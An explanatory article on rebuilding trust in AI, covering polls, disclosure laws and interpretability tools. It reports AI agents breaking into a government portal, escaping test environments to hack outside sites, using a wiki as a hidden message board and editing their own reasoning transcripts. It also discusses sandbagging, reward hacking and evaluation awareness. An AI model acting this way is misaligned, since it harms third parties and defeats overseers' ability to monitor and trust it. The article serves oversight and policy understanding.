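# Transparency, Supply-Chain Risk and Independent Verification as Ways to Rebuild Trust in AI

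## What it means to trust an AI system, and where public trust stands

Transparency, supply-chain security and independent verification are three proposed ways to rebuild trust in artificial intelligence (AI). Transparency means showing how an AI system works and how the company behind it behaves. Supply-chain security means tracing the data, software and services that go into the system. Independent verification means letting outsiders check the company's claims. All three are older than AI. Food makers list ingredients, for example, and accountants audit company books. Applying them to AI became a pressing political issue in 2026, when AI systems that companies were training or testing entered other organisations' computers without permission and most Americans told pollsters that AI was developing too fast.

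### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Calls to "rebuild trust" in AI tend to blur the distinctions between trust (an attitude), reliance (a behaviour) and trustworthiness (a property). A person trusts a system or company when they expect it to do what it is supposed to do. They rely on a system when they act in a way that will go badly if it fails. A system or company is trustworthy when it has the qualities that justify relying on it, whether or not anyone does.

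Trust, reliance and trustworthiness can each exist without the other two. If a hospital installs an AI translator for patients who do not speak the local language, a visitor who has read an admiring article may trust it without using it, even if it garbles drug doses. A night nurse may rightly doubt the translator but rely on it anyway because no interpreter is on duty. Or the translator may be trustworthy, with years of error records to prove it, while the staff neither trust nor use it and telephone an interpreter instead.

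In a 2013 talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the British philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that we should aim for "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust" rather than more trust. The people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted too much. Her companion essay, *How to trust intelligently* (2013), adds that sensible people also want to place their mistrust where it is deserved. To do that, they have to judge whether the other party is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. The answer can vary with the task, so O'Neill might trust a schoolteacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus.

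She also thinks the phrase "rebuilding trust" gets the task backwards, because other people give trust and a company cannot rebuild it. The company can only be trustworthy and give people usable evidence that it is. Her example is a shop that takes back socks without asking questions. The offer would cost the shop a lot if the socks were bad, so customers can learn something about the socks from it. They can't learn this from a glossy statement about quality, which costs the shop the same whether the socks are good or bad.

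Not every demand for evidence helps. O'Neill recalls a midwife who said that the paperwork took longer than delivering the baby, and in the Times Higher Education interview *Onora O’Neill*, she complains that metrics "create perverse incentives". Checks on AI companies could have the same problems, since a company can fill in forms without becoming more trustworthy.

Her test needs some adjusting to fit AI, because she was talking about people and institutions. Competence and reliability carry over fairly easily, as how well and how consistently a system does its task. Honesty fits the company better than the software, and means that what the company says about its system is true and leaves out nothing important. A company's honesty doesn't depend on how good its system is.

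### How developers make and sell a general-purpose model

The systems at issue are mostly general-purpose AI models, which companies train for no single task and sell for a very wide range of uses. The models behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT are examples. The company that trains a model, called its developer, begins with data, which includes text, computer code, images and other material. Much of it comes from the public web, some is licensed, and some is made by contractors or other models.

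Software cuts the text into short pieces called tokens, and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. The model is an enormous list of numbers called weights. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. Repeating this over a vast amount of text produces a model that can continue almost any passage. Engineers don't write the model's rules by hand, so they can't look up why it gave a particular answer.

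A model that only continues text has limited use as a product, so developers train it further. They give it examples of good answers, reward the answers that human raters or automatic graders prefer, and set it tasks with checkable results, such as repairing a program until it passes its tests. They also run evaluations, which test what the model can do or tends to do. Much of this training and testing involves running the model on computers that the developer intends to keep isolated from the outside world.

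Many leading developers then keep the weights on servers they control and sell access. Consumers subscribe to an app, while businesses pay by the token for answers that their own software requests over the internet. Other developers publish the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run a copy. A business that builds the model into a product or service is called a deployer. A bank, for instance, might add its own instructions, documents and branding, and its customers may never find out whose model they are talking to. If the bank only buys access, it sees little beyond the model's inputs and outputs.

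Developers increasingly sell agents too, which are models that work in a loop with tools. The model receives a goal and issues a command, such as opening a web page or running a program. Ordinary software carries out the command and returns the result, and the model issues further commands until the task is finished. A reader may still catch a chatbot's error in the text, but by the time anyone notices an agent's error, it may have already affected another person's computer.

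Several parties therefore depend on each other. Members of the public can name the deployers they depend on, but often not the developers. A business buyer depends on the developer's account of how the model was tested, how secure it is and how customers' data is handled. Governments also buy models, and they depend on developers to report dangers that officials cannot see. The developer depends on its suppliers and testing contractors, and it depends on outside examiners to keep its secrets. People and organisations that have no dealings with the developer can also be harmed by what its agents do.

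### What the polls measure

Much of the evidence on public trust comes from the United States, and a good deal of it measures related attitudes rather than trust itself. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that about half of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, based on a much-quoted Pew Research Center question. *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image* (Tangermann, 2026) gives the figure as 52% of 3,488 respondents, up from 37% in 2021. The question was about the "increased use of AI" in everyday life and did not mention trust, though Tangermann concludes from the results that people trust AI less the more they see of it. In the same survey, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades. That is a concern about what happens if AI works, and people can hold it without doubting AI's competence.

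Survey questions about specific uses of AI come closer to O'Neill's "to do what?" *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 3,488 adults on 22–28 June, in which 60% were uncomfortable with AI in healthcare tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable. Respondents were most open to AI that translates for patients and least open to AI that decides insurance claims. They mostly wanted a human to review the work. They seem to be judging individual uses of AI more than the technology as a whole.

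The public has a lower opinion of the people in charge. Ludwig's *Key finding* (2026) reports that when Pew asked in November 2026 about confidence in various groups to act in the public's interest, 33% of adults expressed confidence in the leaders of technology companies, a lower share than for the other groups in the survey. The question covered technology companies in general. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI* (2026) reports on a survey of 1–5 October that asked about particular people. Elon Musk was viewed favourably by 36% of respondents and unfavourably by 56%, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, by 27% and 53%. Sam Altman of OpenAI had 13% favourable and 22% unfavourable, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic 6% and 12%, but 65% of respondents did not know who Altman was and 83% did not know Amodei. Most people's distrust of AI companies can therefore hardly rest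 on a judgement of the two men who run the best-known ones. Europeans seem to hold similar views. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) describes surveys on both sides of the Atlantic in which people distrusted the executives promoting AI as well as the technology.

The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) put the share answering "about right" at 27%. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) chose "too quickly", and 39% of respondents said that neither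 party could be trusted to handle AI well.

By contrast, Navigator's October survey found opinion of AI improving, with 46% of Americans favourable and 45% unfavourable, compared with 42% and 51% in September. Net favourability rose 16 points among Republicans and 22 among men aged 55 and over. President Trump's summit with AI companies a few weeks earlier might explain the Republican shift, but 59% of Americans had heard little or nothing about the executive order he signed there. Republicans' net favourability was still two points below its December 2025 level, so the October rise was a recovery from a low September score.

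A week later, on 12–18 October, Pew surveyed 5,273 adults. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that more people were worried about AI's speed than before, and that the shares expecting AI to harm the environment and schools had risen sharply. The two results can both be right, because Navigator asked for a general impression and compared one month with the next, while Pew asked, among other things, about AI's effects over the next 20 years.

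Meanwhile, AI use has grown. In Navigator's October survey, 56% of Americans used AI every week, seven points more than in December, and 35% of those with an unfavourable view of AI used it too. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026), from August, mentions that people have asked it about serious matters such as health and household budgets. Some of these people are in the position of the night nurse, while others may be checking every answer, and a poll that counts use does not distinguish between them. It also does not show whether better evidence would change anyone's attitude, so researchers have had to test that by experiment.

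### The agent incidents of 2026

The case for distrust also rested on a documented incident. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a web portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November. The internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, had been assigned to research medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then hacked the portal of another agency, Services Australia, and retrieved public and non-public data.

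OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company told Services Australia on 10 September, in an email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff opened the email about 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, so the Australian government was responsible for some of the delay. But 83 days passed between the break-in and the email, and OpenAI had the incident on file for at least 29 of them. The earlier weeks were a failure of competence, because the company did not know what its own agent had done, and its delay in reporting the break-in after documenting it bears on its candour.

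In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), dated 28 September, OpenAI apologised and acknowledged that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during training and evaluation. The company named four agencies (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers, and the company conceded that it had botched its handling of the affair (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*).

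The Australian case was one of several. OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026), a July entry in a monitor that automatically summarizes press reports, says that an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment. It then hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, and into a customer's account at the cloud company Modal Labs. An August entry, OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), says that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reached outside systems during security tests because the contractor in charge, the Israeli startup Irregular, had a misconfigured test environment.

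The British government's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had also acted without authorisation against real people and organisations during its own evaluations, AAP reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*.

In at least one case, outsiders were the first to notice an AI incident. Fortune (2026) reported that independent researchers had found OpenAI's agents had used a little-visited German programming wiki as a private message board for roughly two months. OpenAI then filed an incident report with the European Commission, according to Insurance Business' *Whoops, we did it again*.

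OpenAI began to disclose more safety incidents. On 16 September it reported six more and introduced a new process for staff to report safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). These were the first reports under a new disclosure framework, according to Forlini (2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). OpenAI disclosed another four in October. It rated two of them "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

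Ranking developers by these lists would be a mistake, because a company that searches billions of old runs and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that never searches. Meanwhile, governments have stopped waiting for companies to act voluntarily. Australia set up a taskforce and plans AI safety legislation for 2027, and a White House accord followed the incidents in the United States.

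Services Australia's position in September shows what outsiders cannot find out about an AI system. With help from penetration testers, its staff could confirm that their portal had a security hole. They could not work out for themselves why an agent with a research task had resorted to hacking, or what training, tools and missing safeguards had contributed. The email's assurance that the agent had touched no patient records rested on OpenAI's own review. An outsider in this position still needs to know how the system works, what it is made from, and who, apart from the company that built it, has checked it.

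## What developers disclose

Disclosure is information that a developer publishes about its models and practices, and outsiders who want to know how an AI system works usually have to start there. A confidential letter to a regulator doesn't count, although the same laws often require both. The main forms of disclosure are system cards, safety frameworks, training-data summaries and incident reports, and outsiders can check some of them much more easily than others.

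### System cards and safety frameworks

A system card, or model card, is a developer's report on a particular model, normally published when the model goes on sale. It describes what the model is for, how the developer tested it and what safeguards it has. Since 1 January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has set out what these reports must contain at a minimum. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, reproduces the law.

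If a company with $2 billion in revenue released a chatbot model in October 2026, SB 53 would require the model's card to list its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. The company would also have to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

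Suppose a model card states that the model works in 40 languages and that it can't usefully help someone make a biological weapon. A customer could check the languages in an afternoon. The weapons claim is much harder to check, because the version on sale will refuse most such questions, and a refusal doesn't reveal what the model would answer without its safeguards. A researcher would need the developer's test questions and a copy of the model without safeguards, and the developer has good safety reasons not to publish either.

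The claim about the outside firm could describe a thorough evaluation or a cursory one. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that external evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. The developer can also lawfully omit the model's size, training compute and training data from the card, since SB 53 doesn't list them as required disclosures.

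A safety framework covers all of a developer's most advanced models and sets out what the company will do about dangerous capabilities. Under SB 53, it must describe how the developer decides that a model could be dangerous, which safeguards it applies, how it reviews them before release and how it protects the weights from theft. It must also cover models that only the company's staff use. The evaluation organisation METR (2025) has released a public-domain template that adds headings on monitoring models after release and on who in the company is responsible for each risk.

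Outsiders can read a developer's framework but can rarely tell whether its staff followed it. The law also lets each developer choose its own danger thresholds, so two companies can both comply while one accepts far more risk than the other.

### Training-data summaries and incident reports

A training-data summary describes in broad terms where a model's training material came from. A California law separate from SB 53 has required developers of generative AI systems to post documentation about their training data since 1 January 2026, according to the bill summary at CalMatters. The European Union (EU) also requires a public summary from developers of general-purpose models. A novelist who reads, for example, that a company trained its model on "licensed books and public web pages" can't tell whether her book was included. She also can't check the summary against the data unless the developer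 publishes the data too.

Incident reports can cover only the problems a developer has noticed, such as the break-ins that OpenAI listed in September and October. Organisations whose systems were affected can check part of a report, as Services Australia did when it confirmed the hole in its portal. But the fullest reports go to regulators in private. California exempts the incident reports it receives from its public records law, and from 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services will publish only an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. The public may therefore learn how many serious incidents there were, but not which companies had them.

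### How much companies choose to publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most systematic attempt to measure what developers disclose about foundation models, another name for general-purpose models. Researchers from Stanford, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Princeton have scored major developers on 100 indicators since 2023. One indicator is whether the company discloses basic facts about the model, such as its size and architecture. The researchers ask each company for a report and, if it declines, collect its public information themselves.

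The latest edition of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published in December 2025, gives 13 companies an average score of 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 but above the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, Meta fell from 60 to 31 and the French developer Mistral from 55 to 18.

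The fall in the average score overstates the decline in disclosure. In 2025 the researchers changed the indicators, making several harder to satisfy, and added four companies, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without those four, the average would have been about 49 or 50, so they account for roughly half of the drop. Still, seven of the nine companies scored in both years did worse in 2025, and only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier.

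*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025) found that companies disclose least about their training data, the computing power they use for training, and how people use the models after release and with what effects. Six companies, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, scored zero on basic information about the model itself. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish their models' weights but scored only 32 and 26 overall, so publishing weights doesn't guarantee openness on other matters. Companies that sell only to other businesses scored much higher than the rest, perhaps because business customers ask more questions before they sign.

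The Index counts what companies publish without testing whether the information is true or the model is safe, so IBM's score of 95 is no evidence that its models are the safest. The scores show how widely practice varied when disclosure was largely voluntary. The researchers concluded that disclosure depended mainly on how much each company chose to prioritise transparency. Companies also have commercial reasons to withhold information about data and computing power. SB 53 took effect a few weeks after the Index appeared.

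### The laws in California and New York

California, New York and the EU now have disclosure laws for the most advanced models, though New York's has not yet started.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Who it covers | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with fuller duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | The same thresholds | All developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for models with "systemic risk" |
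| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same kind of emergency | 2 to 15 days, under a voluntary code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations (single calculations, such as additions). This is a tenth of the American threshold of 10²⁶.

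SB 53 defines a reportable incident narrowly. Three of its four categories require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, the state decided that the incident fell below the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

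Legislators had deliberately narrowed the definition. Late amendments limited some categories to incidents causing actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. In August OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has changed even more. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, explains that the amendments removed a yearly independent audit and a ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They also removed whistleblower protections, which SB 53 has.

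The remaining provisions are close to those of SB 53, but New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. Large developers also have to register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and help fund it. The office can write further rules. Illinois has since passed a broadly similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### "Trust but verify"

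The reasoning behind SB 53 comes from the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, written by a working group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, expanded it in July 2025 to follow the group's "trust, but verify" approach, according to his press release *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting the approach into practice. In it, Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting leaves people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Companies hold much of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own safety practices but makes them disclose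 the evidence behind those practices. Government bodies can then check the companies' claims, and legislators can use what they learn to write better rules. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must also recommend whether to update the law's definitions of the models and companies it covers.

The "trust" in the slogan is closer to reliance, because the state depends on companies' accounts whether or not officials believe them. Verification is also weaker than the slogan suggests. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports and receives confidential risk summaries, and the attorney general can sue, but SB 53 doesn't require an audit or give officials a right to inspect a model. If a company reports that its tests found nothing alarming, the state has no routine way to repeat them. Ziosi and colleagues call the law a first step and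 think California will need a stronger system of outside evaluation and fuller information about serious incidents.

### The EU's rules and Code of Practice

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes, have a model taken off the market and impose fines.

The EU has delayed parts of its AI Act, but the duties for general-purpose models and the AI Office's enforcement powers stayed on schedule (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 (CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026)) and postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

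The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web reported in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) that the requests went to more than 30 recipients and that some were aimed at companies that had not published a training-data summary.

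Most large developers comply with the Act through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. The Code is voluntary, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Companies that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, and others must show it another way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories.

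The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Before releasing one, the developer must send the AI Office a Model Report on the model's risks, safeguards and external evaluations (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*). The report must also describe how the developer intends the model to behave, including which instructions take priority when they conflict (GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*).

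The public sees much less than regulators do. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a developer publishes a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can remove sensitive commercial information. The European system may therefore give the public less information than California's does, although it gives regulators more.

The same chapter requires developers to run their own tests and to have the model tested by qualified external evaluators who don't depend on them financially, operationally or managerially. Developers must give these evaluators adequate access, information, time and computing power. Where appropriate, access includes the model's reasoning records and a version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most tests. Developers may not store or analyse the evaluators' test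 runs without the evaluators' permission.

A developer can skip external evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed the full risk assessment or was on the market before the Code appeared. The second is when it looked for qualified evaluators early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. In that case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

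Charnock and colleagues object that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. The developer is the first to decide how much access is appropriate, and it has an interest in giving less.

The Code's incident rules are broader than California's. The Code requires developers to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, within five days of learning that their model was involved. The Hugging Face hack looks reportable under that wording, but it happened shortly before the AI Office gained enforcement powers. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

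By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had and what they had changed as a result (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Uuk also summarises an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories argue that the most demanding duties still depend on companies' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about matters such as computing power and test results.

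### Omissions, late reports and good writing

A system card can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 99% of requests for help with weapons in English, but omits its own finding that the model refused 60% in Swahili. The card still counts as disclosure, but it fails O'Neill's test of honesty.

Omitting the Swahili figure may also break the law. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a court could find the English figure misleading on its own. The developer could answer that it acted reasonably and in good faith. Someone, most likely an employee, would first have to discover the omission. SB 53 protects staff who work on these risks if they report a violation to the attorney general. If the missing result concerned bad medical advice instead of weapons, the ban would probably not apply,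 because it covers only statements about catastrophic risk and the company's compliance with its own framework.

If a complete and honest card appears three weeks after the model, researchers and later buyers can still use it, but the first customers have to decide without it. Such a delay violates SB 53, which requires developers to publish the report before the model or at the same time. That deadline applies only when a developer makes a model available to others. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was running inside OpenAI, and if its model had never gone to customers, SB 53 would not have required a public report on it. For internal use, large developers only have to send the state a confidential summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments, normally every three months.

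A more general objection is that disclosure rewards good writing. A company with skilled writers can produce a reassuring system card, much like O'Neill's glossy statement about socks, whether or not its model is safe. The Index has a related weakness, because it credits developers for publishing information, regardless of what it shows.

Defenders of disclosure reply that published claims can be checked and enforced. Researchers can test them, employees can contradict them, and under SB 53 the attorney general can sue a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework. AEI argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because it holds developers to their safety commitments. A false claim is riskier than a true one if it can lead to a lawsuit.

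The reply works best for specific claims. A promise to give two outside teams 20 working days with every new model is easy to break and fairly easy to check. A promise to take "a rigorous approach to testing" is hard to break or check, so a company that expects fines for broken promises has a reason to write more vague ones like it. California's maximum fine of $1 million is also small, at less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to face it, so the embarrassment of a public lawsuit would probably deter most developers more than the penalty.

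## What can be seen inside a model

Checking much of what a developer publishes about a model's dangers requires examining the model itself. The ability to do this is called internal transparency, but people use the term for three different things: access to the model, an understanding of how it works, and records of what it did. A university lab with a full copy of a model has access, but may not know what most of the model's billions of parameters do. A bank may have a log of every command its AI agent issued and still not know why the agent closed the wrong account.

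*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating July's Hugging Face hack. Their main evidence was about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning. They couldn't run the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. METR found that the agents had altered about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The changes were small, but METR couldn't rule out more skilful ones that it had missed. Logs that an agent can't edit would have been stronger evidence.

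### What each level of access can reveal

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) sorts access by how much of the system an inspector can reach. The table adds the faults each level can reveal.

| Access | What the inspector can do | Faults it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Query-only ("black-box") | Send inputs and read the outputs | Wrong, harmful or discriminatory answers to the inputs she tries |
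| Partial ("grey-box") | Also see some internal numbers, the probabilities of other answers, or the product's logs | Bad answers that the model nearly gave, and errors caused by the deployer's instructions, documents or tools |
| Full ("white-box") | Also examine the weights, read all the internal activity and retrain the model | Abilities that the model has but doesn't display, some hidden objectives, and the internal steps behind an error |

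Suppose a hospital's AI translator sometimes leaves the English word "once" in Spanish prescriptions, where it means eleven. An inspector who can only query the translator could find the error by submitting thousands of prescriptions. She could use the hospital's logs to check whether the translator was following an instruction to keep medical terms in English. If she had full access to the model, she could look for the internal step where the translation goes wrong. She might still need the training data to learn where the error came from.

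Anthropic had a similar problem when early versions of its model Claude Opus 4.6 answered some English prompts in Russian, Arabic or other languages. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that the model's internal activity represented the users as non-native speakers well before the reply changed language. This led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a reply in the original language.

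"Grey-box" has more than one meaning. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient*, it means a limited view of the model's internals. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), it means access to the logs, instructions and tool records of a deployed product, which a business customer can have without seeing any internals. According to the same paper, a regulator who arrives after an incident typically has only query access unless the developer cooperates. Regulators may therefore start with the least evidence, even though they have the most formal authority.

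Query access is still useful. An inspector can, for example, submit the same CV to a hiring model a thousand times under different names. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that inspectors need at least query access because it produces evidence about the actual system. The paper also treats the results as a reliable guide to how the system behaves in practice, which is less certain now that models can often recognise tests.

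Full access helps most when a model may have abilities it doesn't show. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers trained some models to underperform on tests. Further training on a single correct example restored the models' full performance. It sometimes also improved ordinary models, so a better score didn't prove that a model had been underperforming. An inspector can do this kind of work without her own copy of the weights if the developer lets her run any analysis she likes on its servers.

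### How researchers read a model's internal activity

When a model processes a prompt, it turns each token into a list of thousands of numbers and recalculates the list in each of dozens of layers. Researchers call these numbers activations. The weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, while the activations change with every token. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the activations represent and how they lead to the model's answer.

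The simplest tool is a probe. To build one that detects medical questions, a researcher runs the model on thousands of medical and non-medical prompts and saves the activations from one layer. She then trains a small classifier to give the medical ones a higher score:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

The h's are the numbers in the activation, and the w's and b are values the classifier learns from the examples. Finally, she tests the probe on prompts she kept out of its training.

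Researchers often grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect separation gives 1, and a probe at 0.7 would rank three in ten pairs in the wrong order. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models studied.

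A successful probe shows that the activations contain information that separates the two groups. It doesn't show that the model uses this information, or that the researcher has identified it correctly. If the medical prompts were longer than the others, the probe might only be detecting length. It also matters who publishes success rates. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, reports in *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) that probes can detect, in real time, when a model is cheating to score well on a task.

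Probes find only what a researcher has thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders search more widely. They are small networks that learn a large dictionary of patterns, called features, and rebuild each activation from a few of them:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a feature, each a is the strength of that feature in the activation, and nearly all the a's are zero. A person or another model reads the passages in which a feature is strongest and labels the feature, for example "chocolate in recipes". The label is an interpretation and can be wrong. The dictionary can also lack a feature for an idea that was rare in the text used to build it.

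The natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, consists of two altered copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation into a short passage of ordinary text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that passage alone. Training reduces the squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations, so it rewards passages for being useful to the second copy and does not directly reward them for being true. The finished versions captured 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

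The researchers therefore tested whether the readings matched anything that affected the model's output. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet about a man grabbing a carrot. At the end of that line, the reading mentioned a rabbit, and the model normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the reading, changed related words to match, converted the edited text back into numbers and added the difference to the model's activations. When the added change was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. An intervention like this is better evidence than a reading alone because it shows that the representation helped cause the output. But it worked only about half the time, so the reading captured at best part of the process.

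The readings also contain invented details. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that one reading in the same experiment quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was nowhere in the prompt. Anyone can catch this kind of mistake by checking the prompt, but an invented claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch because there is no original text to compare it with.

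Even an accurate reading of a model's internal activity can leave open whether the model meant to deceive. Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers gave it a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The readings suggested that it had worked out 491 before it used the tool, and a separate analysis based on learned features supported this. Some readings also referred to deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch and hadn't planned to deceive anyone. The evidence for the early calculation is good, but the conclusion about intent depends on how they interpreted the readings.

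### The hidden-objective experiments

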